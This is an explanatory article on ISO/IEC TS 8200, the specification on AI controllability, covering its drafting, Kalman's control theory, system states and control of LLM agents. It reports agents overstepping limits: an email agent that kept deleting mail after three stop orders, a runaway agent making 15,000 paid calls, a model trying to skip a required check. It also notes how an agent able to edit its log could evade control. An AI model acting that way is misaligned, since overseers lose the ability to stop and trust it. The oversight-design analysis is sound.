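# ISO/IEC TS 8200: the international specification on the controllability of AI systems

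## What kind of document this is, and the words the subject needs

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, published the first edition of TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, on 10 April 2024. The 34-page technical specification covers what makes an AI system controllable, how control passes from one person or machine to another, and how to test a system's controllability.

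Two questions about ISO/IEC TS 8200 matter most. The first is whether it covers the objective an AI system pursues, or only people's ability to intervene while the system runs. The second is whether a legislator or regulator could use it as the basis for a binding requirement close to alignment, meaning a match between the system's objective and what the people responsible for the system intend.

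ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines its central term, controllability, as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in the system's functioning. The controller can be an authorised human or another external agent, including a machine, and the definition deliberately leaves this open.

### Stopping a robot, and changing what it is after

An operational intervention changes what a system does now. For example, an operator in a control room might stop a parcel delivery robot when a child runs out in front of it, or steer the robot manually past roadworks and then hand control back to it.

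Now suppose the developer trained the robot by rewarding fast deliveries, and the robot learned to save time by forcing pedestrians off the kerb. The stop button still works every time, but the robot does the same thing on its next trip because stopping it doesn't change what it learned. Fixing that takes goal-level control, which means setting, inspecting or correcting the objective a system pursues, including one it learned in training. The developer has to work out that the robot puts speed ahead of pedestrians, which may not be written anywhere in its code, then retrain it and check that the retraining worked.

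The two kinds of control overlap a little. An operator who can stop the robot gains time to retrain it, and a delivery address typed into a menu is a kind of objective that the operator can change in seconds. But either kind of control can exist without the other. An operator can't send commands to a robot whose radio link is dead, even if its objective is faultless. A robot can also obey every stop command despite having learned the wrong objective.

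The vocabulary of TS 8200 is mostly operational. Its definition of control comes from engineering and means monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting the system when the two differ. If the expected output is a parcel on the doorstep by noon, the pushy robot passes that comparison unless the expected output also covers how it treats pedestrians. TS 8200 defines 31 terms, but "alignment" is not one of them. The word "objective" appears once, in a definition of "function" borrowed from a 2017 vocabulary of systems and software engineering, where it refers to a defined objective, meaning one that somebody has specified.

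However, requirements outside the list of definitions could still apply to training, and the clause on design includes the heading "Training data aspect".

### The committee behind it

ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national standards bodies. The two organisations share a joint committee for information technology, JTC 1, which has a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42. SC 42 originated in a resolution at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The governing boards of ISO and IEC considered the proposal in November 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018.

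Countries, not companies, vote in SC 42, and each has one vote. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. SC 42's job is to lead JTC 1's work on AI standards and to advise other ISO and IEC committees that cover products using AI, from railway equipment to radiotherapy machines. Many outside bodies follow its work as liaisons, including the European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International.

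Working groups within SC 42 draft its documents, and Working Group 3, on trustworthiness, is responsible for ISO/IEC TS 8200. SC 42 agreed in spring 2021 to put the project to a ballot. The choice of group fits the subject, because the specification links controllability to an earlier technical report on trustworthiness. That report describes controllability as a property that helps people trust an AI system, achieved by giving an operator some way to take over.

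### Specification, standard, report

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document, which reflect different levels of agreement among their members. The best known is the International Standard. A technical report only provides information. A technical specification, as ISO describes it, covers work still under technical development, or a subject on which members cannot yet agree on an International Standard. ISO publishes it for immediate use and to collect feedback, and it may later become an International Standard.

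The ISO/IEC Directives set the voting rules for both organisations. A specification needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members that vote (ISO/IEC, 2026). P-members are the national bodies that have signed up to take an active part in the committee. A technical report needs only a simple majority, and it may not contain requirements or recommendations. An International Standard needs the same two-thirds majority of P-members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it (ISO/IEC, 2024). The total includes votes from national bodies outside the committee.

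So a specification has more support behind it than its provisional status might suggest. It must go through a preparatory stage and one eight-week ballot, but it can skip the enquiry stage, at which national bodies beyond the committee comment and vote on a full draft. ISO/IEC also permit competing specifications that offer different technical solutions, provided none of them conflicts with an existing International Standard. They could therefore publish another specification alongside TS 8200 that treats controllability differently.

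| | International Standard | Technical specification | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote needed | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and at most a quarter of all votes against | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Simple majority of P-members voting |
| Room for requirements | Yes | Yes | No |
| First review, 2024 rules | Within 5 years | Within 3 years | No fixed review |
| Maximum life, 2024 rules | No limit | 6 years recommended | No limit |
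| First stability period, 2026 rules | Up to 5 years | Up to 5 years | Up to 5 years |
| Maximum life, 2026 rules | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

### When the review falls due

The last rows of the table matter because the rules are changing just as TS 8200 comes up for its first review. Under the rules that ISO/IEC issued for JTC 1 in 2024, a committee must review a specification within three years of publication, which for TS 8200 means by April 2027. The committee can then confirm, revise or withdraw the text, or start converting it into an International Standard. The same rules recommend confirming a specification only once and keeping it for no more than six years, which would take TS 8200 to 2030.

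A new edition of the Directives came into force on 5 October 2026. Its maintenance rules start on 1 May 2027, when "stability dates" replace reviews at set intervals (ISO, 2026). A stability date is a year chosen by the committee. Users can expect the text to stay unchanged until the end of that year, and the committee must review the document before then. The period for a first edition can be at most five years, so the latest possible date for TS 8200, counting from publication, would be the end of 2029.

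The old three-year limit runs out on 10 April 2027, three weeks before the switch to the new system. ISO has promised committees guidance on the transition, and the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC TS 8200 shows no stability date. It is reasonable to expect a review in 2027, though SC 42 might carry the document over to the new system and review it later.

The old rules recommended a life of six years for a specification, which gave committees a mild incentive to turn it into a standard or let it lapse. The new rules allow any number of confirmations, each valid for up to twelve years, so TS 8200 could remain a specification indefinitely. Converting it into a standard requires a two-thirds vote of the P-members voting and has no deadline.

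### "Shall", "should" and "may"

In any ISO or IEC text, how binding a statement is depends mostly on its verb. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming to conform to the document must meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a conforming organisation may decline. "May" gives permission. "Can", which appears throughout TS 8200, states only that something is possible. These drafting rules are in Part 2 of the Directives, and TS 8200 follows them, according to its foreword.

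The opening of TS 8200 is worded as advice. It says that stakeholders "should" consider and practise the design of controllability, and that designers "can" do so at each stage of a system's life. Its advice on system states, for example that each state last long enough for somebody to test it, is labelled "recommendations". The first part of the overview clause never uses the binding verb "shall". The natural place to look for that verb is clause 7.2, "Requirements on controllability of AI systems", but the introduction presents the document as primarily guidance for design and use.

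Even a "shall" is not binding by itself, because ISO and IEC have no power to make law. A company can decline to buy the specification, which ISO/IEC sell for 159 Swiss francs, or buy it and ignore it. The requirements start to have consequences when a customer writes TS 8200 into a contract, when a law or a regulator refers to it, or when the company advertises that it conforms.

### When following a standard has legal effect

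European law gives more weight to harmonised standards, which the recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) write at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal of the EU, the law presumes that anyone who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and an authority that thinks otherwise has to prove it.

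TS 8200 gives no such presumption, because it is an international document and not a European standard. In principle, a European standard could refer to it or adopt it whole under arrangements such as the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN. The European Commission says that European work relies on international standards by preference, except where they do not fit the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

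That exception has already applied to ISO/IEC 42001, the much better-known international standard for AI management systems. The Commission found that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and asked for a new European standard. Human oversight, which Article 14 of the Act requires for high-risk systems, is also among the ten areas in which the Commission has requested harmonised standards, and is the closest of them to controllability. Anyone who wants to bring TS 8200 into European law should expect the same check against the Act's requirements.

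### How much of the text is public

ISO/IEC's free preview contains the table of contents, foreword, introduction, scope, definitions, clause 5.1 and part of clause 5.2. It stops on page 6 of 34, halfway through a list of categories that designers can use to sort a system's states. Only buyers can read the rest of the overview, the clauses on control and its transfer, the requirements, the design advice and the testing clauses.

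Without a licence, one can responsibly describe those clauses only from their headings, from the definitions and introduction (which describe several of the later ideas in advance), and from licensed or scholarly works that quote them. The headings need careful reading. For example, the title of clause 7.3, "Controllability levels of AI systems", is good evidence that ISO/IEC grade systems in some way, but it doesn't show where the grades fall.

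## Controllability before 2024: from control engineering to the draft specification

Control engineers had used "controllability" in an exact sense for sixty years before ISO/IEC applied the word to AI. That sense comes from *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, a paper that the Hungarian-American engineer Rudolf Kalman presented at a congress in Moscow in 1960. Kalman asked which built-in properties of a machine determine how far any operator, however skilled, can control it.

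### Kalman's test, tried on a cart

Kalman called the machine under control the plant. It might be a car, an aeroplane or a chemical reactor. Its inputs are the quantities an operator can change, such as the position of the accelerator, and its outputs are the quantities an operator can measure, such as the speed. Its state is the smallest set of numbers that, together with the future inputs, is enough to predict what the plant will do.

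Kalman defines a state as controllable if some input signal can bring the plant from that state to equilibrium in finite time. A plant is completely controllable if all its states are. Gilbert (1963) quotes a more general version, also Kalman's, in which some control action can take the plant from any initial state to any desired state in finite time. For the simple plants below, the two versions are equivalent.

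These plants are described by the equation x' = Ax + Bu, where the state x is a column of n numbers, x' is its rate of change, and u is the input. The matrix A describes how the state changes when the input is zero, and B describes where the input acts. To test the plant, an engineer writes out the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B, and counts how many are independent, meaning that none is a sum of multiples of the others. This count is called the rank. If the rank is n, the plant is completely controllable. If it is lower, the input can't steer some part of the state.

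The test works because B is the direction in which the input first pushes the state, and AB is the direction in which the plant's own motion then carries that push. Kalman showed that once one of these columns adds no new direction, no later column will, so the test needs at most n columns.

For example, the state of a one-kilogram cart on a frictionless track consists of its position and velocity, so n is 2. The velocity is the rate at which the position changes, and the force equals the rate at which the velocity changes. This gives A = (0 1; 0 0) and B = (0; 1), with semicolons separating the rows, and so AB = (1; 0). The columns B and AB are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is completely controllable, even though the force never acts on the position directly. The operator can move the cart forward one metre and leave it standing still by pushing with one newton for a second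 and then braking with one newton for another second.

Now suppose the input acts only on the position, so that B = (1; 0). Then AB = (0; 0), the rank is 1, and no input can change the velocity. An example is a toy car whose motor drives it along a conveyor belt at a fixed speed, while the operator controls only the speed of the belt. The operator can move the car to any point along the line, and can hold it still by running the belt backwards, but cannot change the car's own speed. When the belt stops, the car continues at that speed.

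Kalman paired controllability with observability, which means that an operator can work out the plant's state by measuring its outputs for a finite time. Somebody who can see only the cart's position can calculate its velocity from how the position changes, but somebody who can see only its speedometer can never work out where it started. Kalman proved that a plant is completely controllable exactly when a second system, formed by swapping the plant's inputs and outputs and reversing time, is completely observable.

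The rank test assumes that the input can be as strong as the operator likes. Kalman also described what happens when the input has a limit. With a weak motor, the cart can still reach every state, but it takes longer. A broomstick balanced on a palm passes the rank test too, but it falls faster the further it tips, so if the hand's force is capped, it can recover the broomstick only from a limited range of tilts.

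### What carries over to a learned system

Control engineering's pairing of steering and observing a system also applies well to AI. To correct an AI system, an operator must be able to see what it is doing, so as to choose a suitable command, and then send that command. TS 8200 likewise sets two conditions for control. The system must be able to show its states to a controller and to carry out the controller's instructions.

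Kalman (1963) later proved, in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, that the relation between a system's inputs and outputs determines only the part that is both completely controllable and completely observable, so testing a system from outside can miss the rest. In an example from Kalman's 1960 paper, one input drives two identical units and the engineer sees only the sum of their outputs. The sum responds just as a single unit would, so the engineer might well model the pair as one controllable machine. But if the input acts equally on both units, no signal can change the difference between their states.

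People who test a language model by sending prompts and reading the replies are in a similar position. This is only an analogy, because the 1963 proof covers linear systems, where doubling an input doubles its effect, and neural networks are not linear.

For the same reason, the rank test doesn't carry over. In 1960 Kalman knew of only fragmentary results for nonlinear systems and systems with an element of chance. Mathematicians have since found counterparts of the test for some nonlinear systems, but they typically hold only near a given state, and they require the system's equations, which nobody has for a delivery robot in a street full of pedestrians.

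Kalman's theory also assumes a plant that the engineer cannot alter. The desired state comes from outside (Kalman set it to zero to simplify the mathematics), and the plant has no target of its own. Training, however, can build a target into an AI system, and retraining changes the plant itself. Kalman's theory is therefore a good model of operational intervention but is of little use for goal-level control.

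ISO/IEC's version of controllability is weaker than Kalman's in one respect. In Kalman's sense, an operator has complete control only if they can bring the system to every state. ISO/IEC only requires that the controller can intervene in the system's functioning, so a robot that reports its status and obeys a stop command could count as controllable even if the operator can do nothing else with it.

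### Other meanings of the word in ISO standards

Car engineers were already using "controllability" in another sense. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 defines it as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the driver's timely reactions, as *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recounts. Engineers grade a hazard from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), and combine that grade with how severe the harm would be and how often the situation arises.

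The car definition measures whether harm is likely to be avoided, whereas ISO/IEC's AI definition covers only whether somebody can intervene. A delivery robot that obeys every stop command can still hit a child if the command comes too late. The car definition also assumes an attentive driver, so it doesn't fit driverless vehicles. The 2026 paper proposes replacing the driver's reaction with the vehicle's own ability to fall back to a safe state, and adding a measure of how well other road users can predict the vehicle's behaviour.

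TS 8200 draws on several earlier AI documents. The oldest is ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report on trustworthiness. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes the report as a survey that groups controllability with transparency and explainability. TS 8200 notes that the report never formally defines controllability, but it adopts the report's sense of the word, in which an operator has some way to take over.

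TS 8200 took its definition of controllability from ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 International Standard for AI vocabulary. Definition 3.5.6 in that standard refers to "a human or another external agent" where TS 8200 has "controller", so the existing vocabulary already allowed for a machine to be in charge.

A year later, ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) set out a list of qualities for judging AI software. It places "user controllability" under usability and defines it as the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in a timely manner. Unlike definition 3.5.6, it treats controllability as a matter of degree and excludes interventions that come too late. It is inconsistent about who the user is, because the definition mentions only a user, while the clause that explains it refers to a human or another external agent.

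The same standard separately defines "intervenability" as the degree to which an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm or hazard. The robot has good user controllability if a shopkeeper can cancel a delivery from a phone, and good intervenability if the control room can stop it before it reaches the child. TS 8200 overlaps with both, but ISO/IEC distinguish it from user controllability by saying that ISO/IEC 25059 emphasises the interface, while TS 8200 is more about the functions that make control possible.

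The word "control" also varies in meaning between standards. In ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management, it means an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that create risk, and ISO/IEC warn that TS 8200 does not use it that way. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety, uses it for both managing risk and controlling equipment, and TS 8200 shares only the second meaning. TS 8200 also uses the word in the same sense as ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for machine learning, which describes reinforcement learning (training by reward) as a way to achieve control. ISO/IEC add that an external agent can use reinforcement learning to learn how to control an AI system. That agent is then a trained system too, and somebody may need to control it.

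### Automated, heteronomous, autonomous

The title of TS 8200 refers to "automated" AI systems. The ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines a system as automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. A system is heteronomous if it operates under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. It is autonomous if it can change its own goal, or the domain it is meant for, without anyone or anything outside it stepping in, controlling it or overseeing it.

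A table in the vocabulary arranges systems by level, from no automation through assistance to partial, conditional, high and full automation. These six levels all count as heteronomous, and autonomy is a separate level above them. A robot that works all day without help, delivering parcels to the addresses on its list, is fully automated at most. To be autonomous in ISO/IEC's sense, it would need to be able to switch from delivering parcels to patrolling the streets without anyone's involvement.

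This meaning is much narrower than the everyday one. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes the ISO/IEC definition but sums it up as the absence of human oversight, a label that on its own would cover far more systems than the definition does. A lift running in an empty building at night has no human oversight, but it can't give itself any task other than carrying people between floors.

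The definition has also attracted criticism. *autonomous systems*, an overview of competing definitions by the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out that several other definitions treat a system's goals as fixed in advance and let it choose only how to reach them. It raises the question of how a system's goal, if the system can choose it, relates to people's reasons for building the system.

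ISO/IEC 22989 contains a similar tension. It defines an AI system as one that generates outputs for "a given set of human-defined objectives", so a system that replaced those objectives with its own would seem to fall outside the definition. The definition could perhaps still cover such a system if humans need only supply the objectives it starts with.

TS 8200 inherits this vocabulary, but its introduction mentions only automated and heteronomous systems, never autonomy, which leaves open how the specification applies to a system that rewrites its own goal. It also describes heteronomous systems as ranging from "no external control to direct control". That range is hard to reconcile with a definition under which every heteronomous system operates under some outside constraint, unless the systems with no external control are still subject to oversight.

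### From proposal to publication

TS 8200 began as a proposal for a new project, SC 42 document N 890. ISO/IEC opened the pre-draft stage on 11 August 2021, reached the draft stage on 29 October 2023 and published the specification on 10 April 2024.

The scope hardly changed between the proposal and publication. Both versions list four areas in almost the same words: state observability and state transition; the process and cost of transferring control; how to react to uncertainty during a transfer; and verification and validation. Kalman's observability is still recognisable in the first area, and none of the four mentions a system's objective.

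The proposal also based its account of automation on the table of levels in ISO/IEC 22989, which was itself still a draft.

By late 2023 the structure was settled too. ISO/IEC circulated a draft with the same clause headings as the published text, from the concept of controllability to the example test documents in the annexes. The introduction changed more, mostly between the proposal and this draft.

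| Subject in the introduction | Proposal, August 2021 | Draft, late 2023 | Published text, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk from unpredictable behaviour | "end-users" | "users and other persons" | "users and other persons" |
| People whose safety controllability supports | "end-users" | "users" | "users and other persons" |
| Purpose of guiding a system | "to behave as intended and within functional safety limits" | None given | None given |
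| Source of harm when nobody outside intervenes | "wrong decisions or actions" | "decisions or actions" | Decisions or actions |
| Points where control changes hands | "should be considered" | "can be considered" | "can be considered" |
| Effectiveness of control | "needs to be tested" | "can be tested" | "can be tested" |

The most useful change is the addition of "other persons". The proposal's introduction mentioned risks only to end-users, which leaves out people such as a pedestrian whom a delivery robot forces off the kerb. ISO/IEC had added "other persons" to the sentence about risk by the late-2023 draft, and added it to the sentence about safety between that draft and publication.

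Dropping the word "wrong" also broadens the introduction. In the proposal, ISO/IEC warned of bad consequences if a system could take wrong decisions without outside intervention. The published warning covers decisions in general, so it applies without anyone having to show that a particular decision was wrong.

The missing purpose is harder to interpret. In the proposal, external control could guide systems "to behave as intended and within functional safety limits". The corresponding sentence in the published text includes only the claim that control can guide or manipulate systems at various levels of automation. This looks like a retreat from the idea that a system should do what people intend, but there are two reasons to be cautious about that reading.

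One is the next sentence. In the proposal it began "Such requirements can be satisfied", which clearly referred to intended behaviour and safety limits. In the published version ISO/IEC wrote "This can be satisfied", and "this" no longer refers to anything nearby. That looks more like an editing cut than a considered change of policy. The other is that both ideas still appear elsewhere. In clause 5.1, ISO/IEC write that controllability lets an external agent ensure that the system "behaves as expected" and can improve functional safety. But expected behaviour is not quite the same as intended behaviour, and the difference matters if a system has learned a goal that nobody intended.

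The published introduction also omits a reference to deep neural networks. In the proposal, ISO/IEC gave them as an example of a technique that can make a system's behaviour uncertain because a full explanation is lacking. The introduction doesn't mention this lack of explanation either, but in clause 5.1 ISO/IEC say that controllability can be important when a technique cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviour.

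Several of the remaining changes softened the language. In the proposal, a transfer of control "should be easily executable". In the published introduction, it "ideally" stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. The proposal also said that designers "should" consider where to enable transfers, which the introduction changes to "can". These changes are weak evidence of how demanding the specification is, because its requirements are in clause 7.2, not the introduction.

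The proposal already allowed the other party in a transfer to be a human or another external agent. By late 2023, ISO/IEC had also added a statement to the introduction that the document does not "predetermine" who or what is in charge of the controlling. ISO/IEC changed the verb to "presuppose" for publication.

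## The 2024 text: system states and the two conditions for control

Clause 5 of TS 8200 sets out what a controller needs from an AI system. It builds on the engineering definition of control as correcting a system when its output differs from what is expected. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the number on the dial, and switches the heating on if the room is too cold.

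The expected output of an AI system is usually harder to write down than a number on a dial. For example, a company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent is a large language model with access to the company's email, accounts and bank, and the company expects it to pay every genuine invoice once and on time. To control the agent, someone has to turn that expectation into checks that an accountant or a program can carry out.

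### The AI part and the control part

ISO/IEC TS 8200 takes the position that an external agent, rather than the AI system itself, controls the system. It therefore treats a controllable AI system as a "system of systems" with two parts. One part does the AI work, and the other, which counts as external to the first, makes the system controllable.

In the invoice agent, the language model is the AI part. The control part includes the activity log, the approval screen, the stop button and the program that holds the bank password. The same company can build both parts and run them on one computer, because clause 5.1 does not specify how far apart they must be.

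Under this scheme, a separate program that compares each of the language model's payments with the purchase order and blocks mismatches counts as control. If the model rereads its own payments and catches mistakes, it becomes more reliable, but that isn't control. The separation has to be real, because a model that can edit the activity log or read the bank password can get around the control part. Clause 5.1 includes no test for whether the model has such access.

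The wording also doesn't clearly separate the equipment for control from whoever uses it. ISO/IEC use the term "external agent" both for a machine that acts as controller and for the part that makes the system controllable. Taken literally, that could make the approval screen a controller. Treating the accountant as the controller and the screen as a tool makes more sense, unless software decides whether to approve.

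### The two conditions

According to ISO/IEC, developers can achieve controllability if the system meets two conditions:

1. The system can represent its states to a controller in such a way that the controller can control it. It can do this through internal parameters, for example, or through characteristics that are observable from outside.
2. The system can accept and execute a controller's instructions, and this causes the system to change state.

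The first condition is similar to Kalman's observability but less strict, because the controller needs to know only enough to act, and how much that is depends on the task. An accountant who wants to stop a wrong payment must see it before the money leaves, so even an accurate log would arguably fail the condition if it updated overnight.

The second condition has no such qualifier. A stop command that takes an hour to work would satisfy its wording, unless a later clause adds a time limit. Both conditions describe abilities, so neither covers a system that can obey but is not disposed to.

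### States and transitions

ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines a state as "one of several stages or phases of system operation". The definition comes from ISO 21717, a 2018 standard for cars that partly steer themselves within a lane. These cars typically have a few modes, such as off, standby and active, and the dashboard shows the driver the current one.

Kalman treated every combination of position and velocity as a separate state of the cart, whereas an engineer following TS 8200 might need only two states, "moving" and "stopped". TS 8200 describes this kind of grouping as a mapping from a continuous space of parameters to a discrete space of states.

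A transition is the process in which a system changes from one state to another, or returns to the same state. It happens when some condition is satisfied, such as a controller's intervention. Some transitions happen without anyone giving an instruction. For example, the invoice agent returns from paying to idle when the bank confirms the transfer.

TS 8200 also defines the finite state machine, a model with a finite number of states and transitions between them. A traffic light, for example, has three or four states and can go from green only to amber.

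### Stable, safe and out of control

A state is stable if the system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same for a specified period, within a tolerance that depends on business needs. A stable state is not necessarily safe. For example, an agent that sends every payment to the wrong account for weeks may be stable.

A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Every other state is unsafe, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 includes uncertain states in that category. If the log freezes and the accountant can't tell whether the agent is drafting or paying, the agent counts as unsafe until someone finds out which.

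The definition may be too demanding if read literally. An idle agent will sooner or later start drafting, a draft can lead to a payment, and a payment can go to a fraudster, so even "idle" would be unsafe. The definitions don't specify how likely and how direct a consequence must be before it counts, or whose wishes make it "unwanted", so developers have to decide both.

The out of control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. "Feasible" excludes impossible instructions, so an agent isn't out of control if it fails to recall a payment that the supplier has already received and spent.

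This definition corresponds only to the second condition. An agent whose log has frozen is in an uncertain, and therefore unsafe, state, but it may still obey a stop command. The accountant should probably press stop first and investigate afterwards.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 gives four reasons why a system may be out of control: communication interruption, "system defection", resource limitation and security. It adds that there can be others. For the invoice agent, examples of the first, third and fourth are a network failure, a server too overloaded to process a stop command, and an intruder who locks the accountant out.

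"System defection" is harder to interpret because the public text doesn't define it. It is probably a slip for "defect", which would fit well beside a broken connection and an overloaded server. If "defection" has its ordinary meaning of deserting one's own side, the list would include a system that turns against its controller, but one undefined phrase is too little to support a claim that TS 8200 covers disloyal systems.

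### A state table for the invoice agent

ISO/IEC make four recommendations for designing states:

- Every state should be meaningful in terms of the business.
- It should last long enough for people to test it and carry out operations on it.
- Qualified people should be able to observe it by technical means, such as logs and debugging tools.
- A defined set of operations should make it possible to enter the state.

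A designer might give the invoice agent six states.

| State | Observation that reveals it | Instruction that leaves it | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No open task in the work queue | "Process this invoice" | Drafting |
| Drafting | An open draft that nobody has submitted | "Submit" or "cancel" | Awaiting approval, or idle |
| Awaiting approval | A request in the accountant's queue with no decision | "Approve" or "reject" | Paying, or drafting |
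| Paying | An approved payment with no receipt from the bank | "Suspend" | Suspended |
| Suspended | The bank refuses a test request from the agent | "Resume" | Idle |
| Out of control | The agent doesn't acknowledge a test command, or continues after a stop command | None that the agent can execute; an administrator cancels its bank login | Suspended |

"Awaiting approval" follows all four recommendations. Accountants know what it means, it lasts until one of them decides, it appears in a queue, and a tester can produce it by submitting a dummy invoice. "Paying" may not last long enough, because an instant bank transfer takes seconds. The designer could hold every approved payment for ten minutes to give the accountant time to suspend it.

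The last row differs from the others because an agent that is out of control can't, by definition, carry out an instruction to leave that state. Somebody has to act on something other than the agent, such as the bank login. A tester can still put an agent in this state on purpose, for example by disconnecting its command channel.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 also suggests sorting states into categories, which include whether the system is safe or unsafe and whether it is operating as specified. Designers need both distinctions because a system can operate as specified and still be in an unsafe state. This happens, for example, if the specification requires an agent to pay any invoice that matches a purchase order, and a fraudster has copied the order number.

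### How each condition can fail

The first condition fails if a good state and a bad one produce the same observation. An agent that pays a vendor twice uses a real employee or system login, as PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* (2026) points out, so the second payment can look as legitimate as the first. In the table, both would appear as "paying". The designer would need another observation, such as a count of payments per invoice number.

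It also fails if the log records only what the agent reports about itself. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which software outside the model's prompt marks a step as done only when it has a valid receipt for it. If the agent merely writes that it has finished, the software ignores the claim. For the invoice agent, the bank's confirmation would serve as the receipt.

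The second condition can fail even when the controller sees the problem. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to a full email inbox. Yue had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for permission. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026).

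The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent's software condenses earlier messages to make room for new ones. Compaction removed the instruction to wait. According to a screenshot described by Willison (2026), Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing and ordered it three times over the next three minutes to stop, but it kept running commands to delete emails. Yue ran to the host computer and terminated the agent there, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

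The agent was out of control for a controller with only a phone, but Yue could still stop it at the computer. So whether the second condition holds can depend on which route a command takes. The first condition failed only in part, because the chat displayed each command and Yue could see the deletions. However, nothing on the screen showed that the instruction to wait was gone.

The case also shows a weakness in how people set up such agents. "Awaiting approval" existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and once that sentence disappeared, nothing outside the language model made the agent wait.

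### A language model has too many states to list

The table works because paying an invoice has a few recognisable stages, much as a car has modes. The language model inside the agent has no such list of stages. Its billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while it runs, but the text it is processing and the resulting internal activity change from moment to moment.

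*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model does have a finite number of states if each text it can process counts as a state. A text is a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the vocabulary has T tokens and the model can process at most K at a time, there are T + T² + … + Tᴷ possible texts. The model moves to a new state each time it adds a token, and the probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state.

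Zekri and colleagues built a toy model with a vocabulary of two tokens, 0 and 1, and a maximum sequence length of three. Its states are the 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible sequences, and from "01" it can move only to "010" or "011". For the 2020 model GPT-3, they calculated about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions.

Most of those texts would be gibberish, so the realistic number is smaller. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates it at about T × bᴷ⁻¹, where b is the number of tokens that can plausibly come next. Even if b were only 10, GPT-3, with its limit of 2,048 tokens, would still have more than 10²⁰⁵¹ states.

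Formally, a language model fits the definition of a finite state machine, except that its transitions are random. Its states, each consisting of the text so far, follow two of the four recommendations, because an engineer can read the text and enter any state by pasting it in. But each state differs from the next by a single token, lasts a fraction of a second, and means nothing to a non-engineer such as an accountant.

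To get a usable list, somebody would have to group the texts into a few meaningful classes. For the invoice agent, one useful class would be the texts that lead the model to accept a forged invoice. An accountant can't tell whether a text belongs to that class just by reading it, because that depends on how the model will respond.

### Putting the states in the surrounding software

A developer can reply that the states can belong to the ordinary software around the language model. That software is also part of the AI system, and its designer can give it as few states as they like. *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent for engineering simulations, works this way. While planning, it is in a state called ANALYSIS, moves to ASK_HUMAN when it needs information or a review, and reaches ACCEPT only after an engineer approves its output. While carrying out the plan, it can also enter EXCEPTION, a recoverable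 pause for when the agent itself fails. These states are close to the invoice agent's "drafting", "awaiting approval", "paying" and "suspended".

The surrounding software can also enforce the states. In *Soteria* (2026), software tracks the current state and blocks any action that isn't available in it. In one example run, the language model tried to skip a required check. The software blocked the attempt and returned an error message listing the available actions, and the model corrected itself. If Yue's agent had worked like this, with deletion unavailable until Yue approved it, the delete command would have stayed locked even if compaction removed the instruction to wait.

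Not every design with a list of states offers this protection. *UFO3* (2025), a system that coordinates agents on several devices, also uses a finite state machine, but it lets the language model's reasoning choose the next state, although fixed rules can also trigger transitions, for example after an error or a timeout. If the invoice agent could decide for itself to move from "awaiting approval" to "paying", the table would describe its behaviour without restricting it. In TS 8200's terms, the AI part would be performing the function of the control part.

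### What the surrounding software misses

Even with good enforcement, the list of states may be incomplete. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), existing designs of this kind fix the states before a run begins and cannot change them when the agent meets something the list doesn't cover.

*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers an example from a report by the security company Mandiant. A financial company's agent was reconciling a ledger when it found a corrupted value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem and made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in under an hour (Churchill, 2026, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*).

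In a table like the one above, that agent would have been in "drafting" the whole time. "Looping" is a meaningful state, but the table would include it only if a designer had thought of it. Churchill recommends a spending limit that halts the agent automatically, which would work even if nobody had recognised the loop.

Software can also derive states from records of what agents have done. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts small finite state machines from agents' past runs and uses them to predict failures and stop bad runs early. This could reveal states the designer never thought of, although somebody would still have to work out what the new states mean for the business.

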